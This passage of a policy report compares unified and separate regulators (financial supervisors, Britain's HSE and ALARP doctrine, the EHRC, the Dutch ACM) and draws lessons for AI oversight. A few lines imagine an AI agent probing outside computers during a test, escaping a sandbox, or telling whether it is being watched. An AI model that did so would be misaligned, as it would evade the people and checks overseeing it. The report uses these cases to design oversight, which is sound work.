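It would be surprising if such a small change cut the number of crises from 100 to 40. Suppose things would go well 76% of the time without any effort, the regulator's effort adds 15 percentage points when the bodies are separate, and effort falls in proportion to its reward. The results then depend heavily on how reliable the signal is:

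| Arrangement | Chance of a good outcome | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies | 91% | 0.36 |
| Unified, signal wrong 5% of the time | about 90% | 0.16 |
| Unified, signal wrong 20% of the time | 88% | 0.37 |

Sharing information is clearly better with the accurate signal and slightly worse with the poor one. More generally, Foarta and Sugaya show that separation is better when the signal is unreliable enough and the loss from intervening is large enough relative to the loss from a crisis. Separation would never be better if the overseer could commit in advance to ignoring some warnings, but once a bad signal arrives, the overseer loses less by intervening.

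### What an intervention hides

Interventions also make it harder to judge the regulator. Suppose the public thinks the regulator has a 50% chance of being competent. A competent regulator succeeds 95% of the time and a poor one 80%. After a crisis under separate bodies, the public's estimate falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. After an intervention by a unified body with a 5% signal error, it falls only to 29%, because some interventions are false alarms. A government would therefore take longer to realize it should replace a poor regulator.

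This information is most valuable when people are unsure about the regulator. In the model, it can be best to unify the bodies while the regulator's reputation is low, separate them when opinion is divided, and unify them again once nearly everyone trusts it. Foarta and Sugaya offer this as an explanation of why countries such as Britain switch between unified and separate bodies. The 2013 change followed a collapse in the FSA's reputation, which is consistent with the direction of change in the model. The model shows that such a switch can be sensible, but it does not show that British ministers made it for this reason.

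The evidence on separation is also mixed. Foarta and Sugaya cite a study of 140 countries by Eichengreen and Dincer, which found fewer bad loans relative to the economy where bank supervision was outside the central bank. Čihák and Podpiera found in both of their studies that placing an integrated supervisor inside or outside the central bank made no significant difference to its quality. The studies measured different things, and a country can have few bad loans but mediocre compliance with international standards.

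The model's comparison of unified and separate regulators apparently never appeared in a journal. Foarta and Sugaya published a related model in *Wait-and-See or Step In?* (2021), where a funder can stop a policymaker's project before its result is known. This model keeps the idea that stopping a project hides what would have happened, but it drops the comparison of regulators. The claims about regulatory structure therefore rest on the 2017 draft.

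AI oversight might be split in a similar way, between a team that checks developers' safety work and another that can order a developer to switch an agent off. If an agent in an internal test starts probing outside computers, switching it off disrupts very little, so the second team should hear about it at once. Switching off an agent that thousands of hospitals rely on would be very disruptive, so an unreliable warning could do more harm than good. Officials could also recover some of the information lost by stopping an agent early. Engineers can copy the agent into a sandbox and watch what it does next, provided it can't tell that it is in one, whereas nobody can rerun a bank's last month to see whether it would have failed.

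The model fits catastrophic risks badly because it assumes that an overseer with no information would let things continue. With a 90% chance of success and an intervention cost of 1, that assumption fails once a crisis costs more than 10. A separate overseer would then intervene every time, which amounts to banning the activity until somebody supplies evidence that it is safe. The choice would be about what evidence to demand, which the model does not address.

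### Applying old tests and writing new ones

Most of this research is about how regulators apply existing doctrine. Bank examiners inherited a rating scale and applied it repeatedly. When American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* described the rotation study, the FDIC was examining 4,193 state-chartered banks and the Federal Reserve another 826. With that many banks, researchers can detect even a small difference between examiners. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator could apply its tests quite unevenly for years before anyone could prove it.

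Čihák and Podpiera also needed an agreed international standard to grade supervisors against. If the banking principles had left out an important danger, a supervisor could have scored 120 while ignoring it. AI safety officials still have to decide which dangers their standard should cover. An integrated body might write better tests because its staff see more kinds of failure, or it might commit too early to a bad test, as the Federal Circuit did with its test for obvious patents. The financial studies can't show which would happen, because none of them measured how regulators invented a test.

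The findings on consistency apply better to AI. Once an AI regulator has a test for isolating agents, applying it to one developer after another will be more like bank examination. The rotation study suggests that legislators should then consider whom the examiners answer to, and whether those people lose jobs or investment when a developer fails the test.

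## A general safety regulator that made doctrine: the UK Health and Safety Executive

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces safety law in factories, building sites, farms, chemical plants and offshore oil platforms. It wrote many of the tests it applies, whereas bank examiners mostly apply tests written by others. HSE officials took a phrase from a judgment about a coal mine and developed it into a way of deciding how safe is safe enough in almost any industry. Governments have also moved the regulation of some industries into HSE after disasters, and later moved some of it out again, so HSE's history bears on both general and dedicated regulators.

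### Why Britain merged its inspectorates

Before 1974, Britain had separate inspectorates for factories, mines, farms, explosives, nuclear installations and alkali works (chemical works that gave off harmful fumes). Parliament had usually dealt with one danger at a time. *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022) describes the result as nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. A minister admitted in Parliament that the public couldn't always tell whether factory or alkali inspectors were responsible for a works' emissions (Hansard, *Safety and health*).

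In 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) traces how an administrative wish to tidy up the law grew during the 1960s into a much deeper question about the role of the state. The committee reported in 1972 that there was too much law and that more inspection wouldn't fix the problem. It saw "severe practical limits" on what outside agencies could achieve (quoted in Payne, 2018, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*).

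Robens wanted one Act with a few general duties, which would make whoever created a risk responsible for controlling it. He also wanted a single authority to take over the inspectorates. On the day the report came out, the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told Parliament that the authority would replace "the present range of separate administrative arrangements" (Hansard, 1972). Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. The Act created a commission to make policy and HSE to employ the inspectors and enforce the law. The commission's members came from employers, unions and local authorities. The two bodies merged in 2009.

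The inspectorates merged much less than Robens had intended. The agriculture ministry objected to losing its inspectors and kept them until 1977. In 1982 the commission's first chairman, Bill Simpson, told MPs that a unified inspectorate was neither necessary nor desirable. The factory, farm and quarry inspectors eventually joined one division, but the nuclear and railway inspectorates stayed separate for as long as they belonged to HSE. The railway inspectorate had moved to HSE in 1990, after the Clapham Junction train crash. Myers and his collaborators used to work for HSE and say that others may see the history differently, but these facts are not especially favourable to HSE.

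### A roof fall and a pair of scales

The main test in the 1974 Act, whether a precaution is "reasonably practicable", predates the Act. A section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a man called Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which replied that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the failure wasn't "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains.

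The Court of Appeal found for the widow in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave the risk alone only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the sacrifice far outweighing the risk. So the law expects a company to pay for a safety measure even when it costs slightly more than it is worth.

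HSE's test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which it treats as requiring the same thing as the 1974 Act's phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates the test with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to stop five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be.

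One judge's sentence is a narrow foundation for all this. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a civil claim for compensation that came 25 years before the Act, whereas HSE uses it to interpret criminal duties. HSE accepts that the courts have said little about what the test requires. Its officials therefore had to settle most of the practical questions themselves:

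- The greater the risk, the more lopsided the scale must be before a company can refuse to act. HSE knows of no authoritative case on this point but believes it is right.
- A company's ability to pay doesn't count, because otherwise poorer companies could run more dangerous plants.
- One accident that kills ten people weighs more than ten accidents that kill one person each.
- If several options would pass, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.
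- An old plant may remain somewhat more dangerous than a new one, since adding a safeguard later usually costs more than designing it in.

HSE's inspectors usually compare what a company does with "relevant good practice", meaning precautions that officials have already accepted as meeting the test, such as a guard over a machine's moving parts. Inspectors therefore seldom do any calculations. A company that follows good practice doesn't have to weigh the costs again, and a company can't use a cost calculation to justify doing less. But a practice doesn't count as good just because the whole industry follows it, and HSE can withdraw its acceptance when a better method becomes affordable. This makes the doctrine unusually adaptable. If the price of a gas detector falls from £100,000 to £1,000, companies may have to install one even though the law hasn't changed.

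### How much risk is too much

Weighing a safety measure against its cost can't settle whether a risk is so high that nobody should run it at all. HSE took up that question because of a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. Until then, many experts had thought the subject too difficult for the public, or likely to alarm people needlessly.

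HSE published its answer in 1988, collected comments, and defended it at a second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. It then revised the document as HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). The framework has three regions. At the top, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. At the bottom, it is "broadly acceptable", and officials won't usually ask for more. In between, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if the company has reduced it as far as ALARP requires. HSE marked the boundaries with a person's yearly risk of death:

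| Yearly risk of death | How HSE uses it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The boundary of the broadly acceptable region |

Officials based these figures mainly on risks that people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE thought the public should face no more than a tenth of that, which was also about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The risk of being electrocuted at home was roughly one in a million, and it didn't stop people from using electricity.

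HSE's answer to anyone who objects that fishermen's tolerance of danger doesn't make the danger right was that final judgements belong to the people who bear the risk. The inquiries did change the doctrine. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 on risk to the public. HSE adopted it as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because they could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general. Barnes also wanted the average risk to a plant's workers to stay below 1 in 5,000. HSE rejected this as a standard because a company could improve its average by counting more office staff.

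### What is a safer chemical plant worth?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example in 2003 prices. Engineers estimate that a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year, and it will run for another 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. For each kind of harm, the benefit of removing the risk is the number of people multiplied by the value of protecting one of them, the yearly chance and the number of years:

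| Harm | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 × £207,200 × 0.00001 × 25 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 × £20,500 × 0.00001 × 25 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £300 × 0.00001 × 25 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending no more than £9,283. Under ALARP, officials multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor, which HSE thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 in this case. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

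Suppose the only suitable safeguard costs £150,000, about 16 times the benefit. The company seems free to refuse it if its estimate of the risk is right, but HSE warns that estimates of rare accidents can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the true chance of an explosion is three times the estimate, the spending limit rises to about £280,000 and the company should buy the safeguard. HSE wouldn't find the refusal convincing unless the company had used cautious figures from the start.

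Engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion partly from records of how often valves and pumps fail, but an AI regulator would have no comparable records for frontier models. If its estimate were 1,000 times too low, it would set the limit at £93,000 instead of £93 million. Officials could still compare risk with cost where one of them is close to zero. For example, cutting an agent off from the internet during a test that doesn't need it costs almost nothing, so even a small and uncertain risk would justify doing so.

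### From reactors to chemicals and pipelines

By 1992, HSE was applying the nuclear framework to other major industrial risks. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to every hazard under the 1974 Act, so that officials would reach consistent decisions across industries. More than 150 people and organisations commented on the draft, and HSE reported that none identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties.

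The three regions were easier to apply to other hazards than the numerical limits were. HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries are far safer than the limits require. In 1999–2000, for example, a construction worker's risk of dying at work was about 1 in 21,000. For chemicals that workers breathe in, officials often couldn't relate exposure to a probability of death. They set maximum concentrations instead, treated anything above the maximum as intolerable, and required employers to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

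HSE sometimes acted even when a risk was low enough to count as broadly acceptable. Domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which is inside that region. But some of the victims were tenants, often young, whose landlords had skipped a cheap safety check, and HSE took firm enforcement action. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, based on a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. An accident that kills 50 or more people at one major site is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE cautioned that this figure might not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

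Specialist divisions turned the general principles into detailed advice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, describes this arrangement. The disproportion factors came from one of these divisions, the nuclear directorate. According to HSE, the directorate starts from figures that HSE gave the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The directorate responsible for other hazardous industries then adopted similar rules of thumb.

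Companies adopted the method too. UKOPA, the association of companies that run Britain's onshore pipelines, published its own guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), with worked examples and a section on Irish practice. But doctrine can lose some of its meaning as it spreads. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, who are risk consultants, argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often gets the targets wrong. This could happen if a company judges each possible accident separately. If a plant has ten possible accidents, each with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing a particular neighbour, each looks tolerable on its own, but together they give the neighbour a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

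### Piper Alpha and the safety case

HSE also had a method for making companies prove they had controlled their risks. In June 1974 an explosion destroyed much of a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and killed 28 people. An advisory committee to the new health and safety bodies developed rules for similar sites. Operators had to tell the regulator what dangerous substances they held and submit a safety report for inspectors to assess. The report was an early form of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use.

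Oil platforms stayed outside this system. The Department of Energy regulated their safety and also promoted oil production. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Many of them died waiting in the accommodation block because smoke and flames made rescue impossible.

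Lord Cullen's public inquiry found the department's inspections superficial. He thought detailed equipment rules had encouraged companies to focus on compliance instead of looking for the dangers on their own platforms. He recommended moving offshore safety to HSE, which already regulated major hazards on land by setting goals. The government did so in 1991, two decades before the United States split its own offshore agency.

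Under regulations made in 1992, each installation needed a safety case that HSE had accepted. The operator had to identify what could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced those risks as far as ALARP required, and explain how people would survive long enough to escape. At Piper Alpha, the operator would have had to ask how a night shift learns that a pump is out of service and how long the accommodation block would keep out smoke.

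The evidence that safety cases work is encouraging but thin. No accident on that scale has happened on a British platform since. But if the old system would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, a gap of 33 years would occur by chance about 27% of the time. An accepted safety case also didn't guarantee good upkeep. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE's inspectors examined nearly 100 installations and often found safety-critical equipment in poor condition. A safety case failed more seriously in the armed forces. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, a review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe.

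AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A developer that has already announced a launch date will want an argument for releasing its model, and an official who can't test the model may end up judging that argument by how well it is written.

### The nuclear inspectors leave

In 2011 the government turned HSE's nuclear inspectorate into the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an agency within HSE that became an independent public corporation in 2014. Ministers were planning new reactors and wanted a regulator that could recruit and pay nuclear specialists more flexibly. They also wanted one body to regulate nuclear safety, security and transport.

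The doctrine hardly changed when ONR became independent of HSE. ONR still links its decisions to HSE's 2001 framework and describes its own guidance as reinforcing that framework. This is good evidence that the doctrine is durable. It also weakens any claim that ONR's separate status improved its doctrine, because ONR inherited most of it from HSE, a general regulator that had relied on nuclear specialists to write it.

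The complaints since then have been about cost. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* listed clearer guidance on gross disproportion among possible improvements. In November 2025 a government taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, made 47 recommendations for reform. It thought that regulators and companies had become too cautious and were spending heavily on measures that made very little difference to safety. It also wanted a single commission to take the final decision on a nuclear project, because a developer still had to satisfy environmental, planning and defence authorities as well as ONR. The government accepted the recommendations in principle.

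A dedicated regulator therefore hadn't ended fragmentation. It had given one of the several bodies involved a narrower subject.

Officials have so far kept ALARP but tried to change how people apply it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, drawn up with the industry and its regulators, accepts that uncertainty about the test can add cost and delay. It encourages companies to discuss more openly with regulators what is proportionate. In 2026 ONR began consulting on a new version of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, which its inspectors use to assess safety cases. If the new version leads inspectors to accept less protection for small risks, reactors might become cheaper without becoming noticeably more dangerous, though, as with the NRC's recent changes, it may take decades to find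 out.

### High-rise buildings arrive and leave

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up its flammable cladding and killed 72 people. Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, reviewed the building rules for the government and recommended much stricter oversight of tall residential buildings. The government set up a new Building Safety Regulator within HSE. The people responsible for an occupied tower now had to prepare a safety case, much as oil companies did for a platform. From October 2023, developers also needed the regulator's approval before starting to build a new tower.

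The law gave officials 12 weeks to decide on a new building, but in 2025 a decision typically took about nine months. The delays kept developers from starting homes that the government badly wanted and held up some repairs to dangerous cladding.

HSE's breadth may have contributed to the delays, since tall buildings were one subject among many for its managers, but a shortage of specialists mattered more. HSE had few building control experts, so it had to assemble a team for each application from local councils and fire services, which were short of the same people. Many applications were also incomplete. Developers complained that nobody had told them what evidence would be enough, and officials said developers couldn't show how their designs met the law. So HSE had a well-known general principle and a long history of safety cases, but very little doctrine about what a good application for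 a tower block looked like.

In January 2026 the government moved the regulator into a new body under the housing ministry. It said the change would give building safety more focused leadership and prepare for a single construction regulator, which the Grenfell inquiry had recommended in 2024 because responsibility for construction was too scattered. The government had already appointed new leaders and begun to bring more specialists in-house in 2025, while the regulator still belonged to HSE, so faster approvals after the move wouldn't prove that separation worked.

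### Did breadth or specialism do the work?

HSE's defenders can point out that a test from a coal mine spread to nuclear power, then to chemical plants, oil platforms and pipelines. Officials were able to use safety reports for chemical sites as a model offshore within a few years of Piper Alpha. A separate oil regulator might have invented something similar, but the energy department had regulated platforms for years without doing so. Someone also had to decide to apply the nuclear framework elsewhere, and HSE's leaders had the authority to do so and a reason to want consistency.

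But specialists seem to have developed most of the doctrine. The nuclear framework began with an inquiry into a reactor, and HSE's chief nuclear inspector helped to write it. In 1992 the offshore inspectors had their own policy, operations and technology branches. Inspectors in different industries used different detailed tests, and HSE never created the unified inspectorate that Robens had asked for. The doctrine also spread between people who didn't share an employer. A court set the original test before HSE existed, ONR kept the framework after leaving HSE, and the pipeline companies wrote their own guide.

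The building regulator comes closest to separating the two explanations, because HSE supplied a general principle and a broad remit but had few building specialists. Approvals slowed badly, though any new regulator might have struggled with a strict new law and unprepared applicants. This is only one case, but it suggests that a broad body can bring a good idea to a new industry but can't apply it there without people who know the industry well.

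HSE also had an advantage that no AI regulator would have at first. When it opened in 1975, factory and mine inspectors had been investigating accidents for more than a century, so officials could point most companies to a known precaution. AI agent developers have very little good practice to copy, and some of their common practices, such as relying on sandbox tests, may turn out to be inadequate.

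## When specialist rights and consumer bodies joined larger ones

The inspectorates that joined HSE mostly kept their own staff and detailed tests, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a larger body absorbs a specialist completely. The merger of Britain's equality commissions came closer to complete absorption. Britain had separate commissions for race, sex and disability until October 2007, when the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) took over their work. The EHRC also became responsible for age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and human rights, according to Bodleian Libraries' *Equality and Human Rights Commission*.

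Equality law is an imperfect analogy for AI safety. Courts decide what counts as discrimination, and a commission influences them mainly by choosing which cases to support and by telling judges how it interprets the law. An AI regulator that licensed developers would develop much more of its doctrine itself. But both kinds of body have to decide which problems to assign their limited staff to, and a specialist's subject could easily get less attention after a merger.

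### One commission instead of three

A Black woman whose employer refuses to promote her may not know whether the reason was her race or her sex. Before 2007 she could go to either of two commissions, one for race and one for sex. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which replaced them, could look at the whole case and give employers one set of advice. Parliament also gave the EHRC some powers that only the disability commission had held before, such as making binding agreements with employers.

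The main argument against merging is that the specialist subject can lose attention. A race commission has to spend its whole budget on race, but when it becomes one team among several, managers can move its staff to other work. Hyman and Kovacic (2014), in *Why Who Does What Matters*, point out that outsiders seldom see such choices when a single agency makes them internally. Both have worked at the FTC, and Kovacic has chaired it.

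The EHRC helped make new doctrine. *The Commission's work*, published by the EHRC, describes two age discrimination cases that reached the Supreme Court. In the first, West Yorkshire Police began requiring a qualification that would have taken an employee, Mr Homer, four years to get, when he was due to retire in three. The EHRC intervened, and the Court found that the requirement was indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule which looked neutral put one group at a disadvantage. It told an employment tribunal to reconsider whether the police could justify the rule. In the second case, a law firm had made a partner, Mr Seldon, retire at 65. The Court accepted some of the firm's reasons for having a retirement age but asked a tribunal to consider whether 65 was appropriate and necessary.

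The merged body was working on age, which none of the three old commissions had been responsible for. The cases don't show what happened to doctrine on race, sex and disability. The merger also wasn't what extended the idea of indirect discrimination from race and sex to age, because the government had already written it into the age rules.

### Fewer cases and much less money

HRreview's *Equality and Human Rights Commission resolves a third of cases* reports that the EHRC had used its enforcement powers in more than 300 cases about 18 months after they took effect. It had successfully concluded a third of them, about 80% of those without legal action, so it had settled roughly 80 cases informally and taken legal action in about 20. Settling saves money, but it produces no ruling that other employers have to follow. Kovacic (2006), in *Using Ex Post Evaluations to Improve the Performance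 of Competition Policy Authorities*, counts policymaking by settlement among the reasons agencies should evaluate their past decisions.

Enforcement later declined. *Reform and renewal of the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (Ali and Pegram, 2026) cites a 2019 report by Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee, which found that enforcement fell significantly between 2009 and 2018 from an already low level. The paper also cites an official disclosure showing that the EHRC started no legal proceedings between 2019 and 2024. The commission seems to have intervened in fewer than 50 cases during that time. However, it can pay for other people's lawsuits, and the *EHRC annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* reports that it supported 45 cases through a scheme for victims of alleged race discrimination.

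The committee's comparison begins two years after the merger, so it can't show whether the three separate commissions had enforced the law more than the EHRC. It also covers a period of severe budget cuts. Ali and Pegram report that the EHRC has lost 76% of its budget and 62% of its staff since 2010. If the 76% isn't adjusted for inflation, the budget fell from about £71 million in 2010 to the £17.1 million at which it has been frozen since 2012. The UK government also ended its legal grants programme in March 2012 and planned a new advice service, according to its *Policy equality statement*.

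Budget cuts don't fully explain the problems at the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which began before the cuts. Half of the commissioners resigned in 2009 over internal mismanagement. In 2011 the National Audit Office accused the EHRC of mismanaging more than £2 million.

Ali and Pegram also report that the EHRC never really merged internally. Before it opened, officials had planned how to combine its equality and human rights work, but its first leaders didn't adopt the plan and concentrated on keeping the different internal groups satisfied. Managers often blocked or abandoned later attempts to train staff across subjects or lend them to other teams.

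Human rights seem to have lost the most attention. The EHRC has stronger powers under the Equality Act, which covers employers and businesses, than under the Human Rights Act, which binds only public bodies. Staff tended to rely on the law they knew better. Race and disability, two of the absorbed subjects, may also have lost attention. Ali and Pegram find that the EHRC took a very visible position on gender recognition but was largely absent from public debate about institutional racism and the rights of disabled people.

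Their report is informed but one-sided. It draws mainly on a one-day workshop and interviews with two former commissioners, and the EHRC declined to take part. Still, Ali and Pegram don't recommend splitting the EHRC up again. They think better leadership and more joint work could make the existing structure succeed, and they note that Ireland and Australia have also combined equality with human rights, with varying success.

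### A shared formula for Dutch regulators

When Hyman and Kovacic wrote *Competition Agencies with Complex Policy Portfolios* (2013), about 120 jurisdictions had competition laws, and in more than half of them the agency that policed mergers and cartels had other duties too. On 1 April 2013 the Netherlands merged its competition authority, which already regulated energy and transport, with its consumer authority and its post and telecoms regulator. Spain merged its competition authority with several industry regulators the same year but left consumer protection outside the new agency.

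The new Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) described its first 18 months in a paper for the OECD's *Roundtable on Changes in Institutional Design of Competition Authorities* (2014). Saving money was an important aim of the merger, and ministers also expected staff to share knowledge more easily. ACM (2013) predicted in its draft strategy that overlap between the old authorities would disappear.

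The clearest gain in consistency came from a formula. Regulators limit what energy and telephone networks charge, but the limit has to leave investors a reasonable return. To set it, regulators estimate a company's weighted average cost of capital, which averages the returns that its lenders and shareholders expect. They commonly estimate the shareholders' part like this:

Expected return = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

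The risk-free rate is what a very safe investment pays, and the market risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding shares in general. The company's β measures how strongly its shares move with the market.

Suppose an energy regulator uses 2% for the risk-free rate and 5% for the premium, while a telecoms regulator uses 3% and 6%. For two networks with a β of 0.8, the energy company's shareholders get 2 + 0.8 × 5, or 6%, and the telecoms company's get 3 + 0.8 × 6, or 7.8%. This difference arises solely because the two regulators made different assumptions about the same economy. If each network has €1 billion of shareholders' money, telephone customers pay €18 million a year more than energy customers.

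ACM needed more than a year to agree on common values for the risk-free rate and the premium, and it let other parts of the calculation vary by industry. For AI, regulators could similarly share one estimate of how often a model escapes from a sandbox, while each judged how much harm an escape would do in its own industry.

ACM also reported faster work on individual cases. In 2008 the separate competition and telecoms authorities had to negotiate over conditions for a fibre network joint venture involving the telephone company KPN. When KPN wanted a larger share of the venture in 2014, a single team with experts from both fields handled the case.

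The Dutch merger may have gone more smoothly than the British one partly because the staff had more in common. Carrigan and Poole list employees' professional backgrounds, the distance between offices and shared systems among the things that can strengthen or undo a formal restructuring. The Dutch authorities already employed similar mixes of lawyers and economists, and in the first year about 30% of staff took on another department's work. ACM thought this mobility would also reduce the risk of capture. Sharing a computer system went less well. ACM had quickly chosen one of the three old systems, and its faults caused a lot of frustration.

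ACM acknowledged that it might lose some of its competition and consumer work. The law requires it to do certain jobs, many of them in industry regulation, but lets it choose which competition and consumer cases to pursue, so those cases are easier to drop when staff are short. But its chairman, Martijn Snoep, wrote in *More competition is not always the best solution* that consumer protection had become tougher since the merger, and that more than 63,000 people contacted ACM each year. He was defending his own organisation, though, and the number of people asking for help doesn't show how good the help was.

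A merger may also reduce criticism between regulators. A separate competition authority can complain that a telecoms regulator is controlling prices for longer than necessary, but ACM worried that managers in a merged authority might quietly support each other's projects instead. The same could happen if the people who test AI models joined the same organisation as the people who write the tests.

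Dutch law requires an outside evaluation every five years, and the minister had promised one about two years after the merger, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Zelfstandige bestuursorganen* (2015). Consultants have now produced three:

- KWINK groep's *Evaluatieonderzoek ACM* (2015), on the first years;
- Bok-Wicherts, Boot and colleagues' *Evaluatie van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (2020), on April 2015 to March 2020;
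- *Evaluatie ACM*, on April 2020 to March 2025, which gave a mostly positive picture.

All three cover periods after the merger, so they can help show whether ACM was improving, but not whether three separate authorities would have done just as well.

### Who should do what

Hyman and Kovacic offer seven criteria for deciding which agency should have which job. They developed them partly to judge the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which combined work from seven agencies. Applied to the EHRC, the criteria give roughly these results:

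| Criterion | Question | The EHRC |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the jobs fit together? | Race, sex and disability fit well, human rights less so |
| Brand and credibility | Do staff and outsiders know what the agency stands for? | Weak, with an unclear identity |
| Capacity and capability | Does it have enough people, money and legal powers? | Some stronger powers, but far fewer people |
| Resilience | Can it adapt when circumstances change? | Fairly good, since it could take on age discrimination |
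| Cohesion | Do its teams work together? | Poor |
| Effects on other bodies | Does the change damage useful work elsewhere? | Probably some, as relations with outside groups broke down |
| Politics | Does it have enough political support? | Poor, judging by its budget |

Hyman and Kovacic consider political support the most important criterion, followed by coherence, then capacity and capability. On that ranking, the EHRC's problems aren't surprising. The three equality commissions belonged together reasonably well, but the combined body lacked the support and staff to do all its work. Hyman and Kovacic admit that their criteria are "squishy", though, and it is easy to make them fit a case once the outcome is known. The criteria also can't show whether three small commissions would have survived the same cuts. Each one's supporters might have defended it, or ministers might have closed the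 weakest.

The criteria are more useful as a list of questions to ask before a reform. One question that is easy to forget is how the reform would affect other bodies. Hyman and Kovacic warn that people will leave existing agencies for a new one if it pays far more than the civil service. An AI regulator with salaries close to developers' could recruit Ofcom's machine learning specialists and leave Ofcom less able to deal with AI in its own field. The new regulator might then look successful while safety doctrine elsewhere got worse.

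### Why merger evidence is weak

Governments rarely merge agencies without changing other things too, which makes the effect of a merger hard to isolate. The EHRC got new subjects and powers when it opened, and the Equality Act 2010 then replaced the separate laws on race, sex and disability. ACM later took on work under the EU's Digital Services Act. Comparing the Dutch merger with the Spanish one would hold EU law constant, but Spain was in a much deeper economic crisis in 2013, and only the Dutch merger included consumer protection. The effects of merging or splitting financial regulators are hard to isolate for much the same reason.

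A merger also brings disruption before it brings benefits, as staff move offices, learn new systems and spend time on internal arguments. In the Netherlands, a law harmonising procedures from about 20 statutes took effect only in August 2014, 16 months after ACM opened. The second evaluation covers the period from April 2015, so the first probably covered no more than eight months under the new procedures. The EHRC's budget started to collapse at about the time any benefits should have appeared.

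A comparison group would help separate the effect of a merger from that of a budget cut. Suppose a race commission brought 50 cases a year before it joined a larger body and 30 afterwards, while a similar commission that stayed separate had the same budget cut and went from 40 cases to 28, a fall of 30%. A 30% fall would have left the race commission with 35 cases, so the merger might account for five of the 20 lost cases. But similar commissions are hard to find, because governments usually merge all the obvious candidates.

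Even a perfect comparison of case numbers would measure only activity, and the quality of doctrine could rise or fall independently. Ottow (2014) noted in *Erosion or innovation?* that competition law research had paid little attention to how merged authorities were designed or how they put their goals into practice.

### Better ways to measure doctrine

One measure is how often courts overturn a regulator's decisions. This information is often public. ACM's annual report for 2025, for example, has a chapter on its court cases. But it takes many cases to detect a change. If courts overturned 30% of 40 appealed decisions before a merger and 20% of 40 afterwards, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, as large as the improvement. Researchers would need nearly 150 appeals in each period for the difference to be twice its standard error. A timid regulator can also avoid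 defeats by taking only cases it is sure to win, so researchers should also count the cases it declined.

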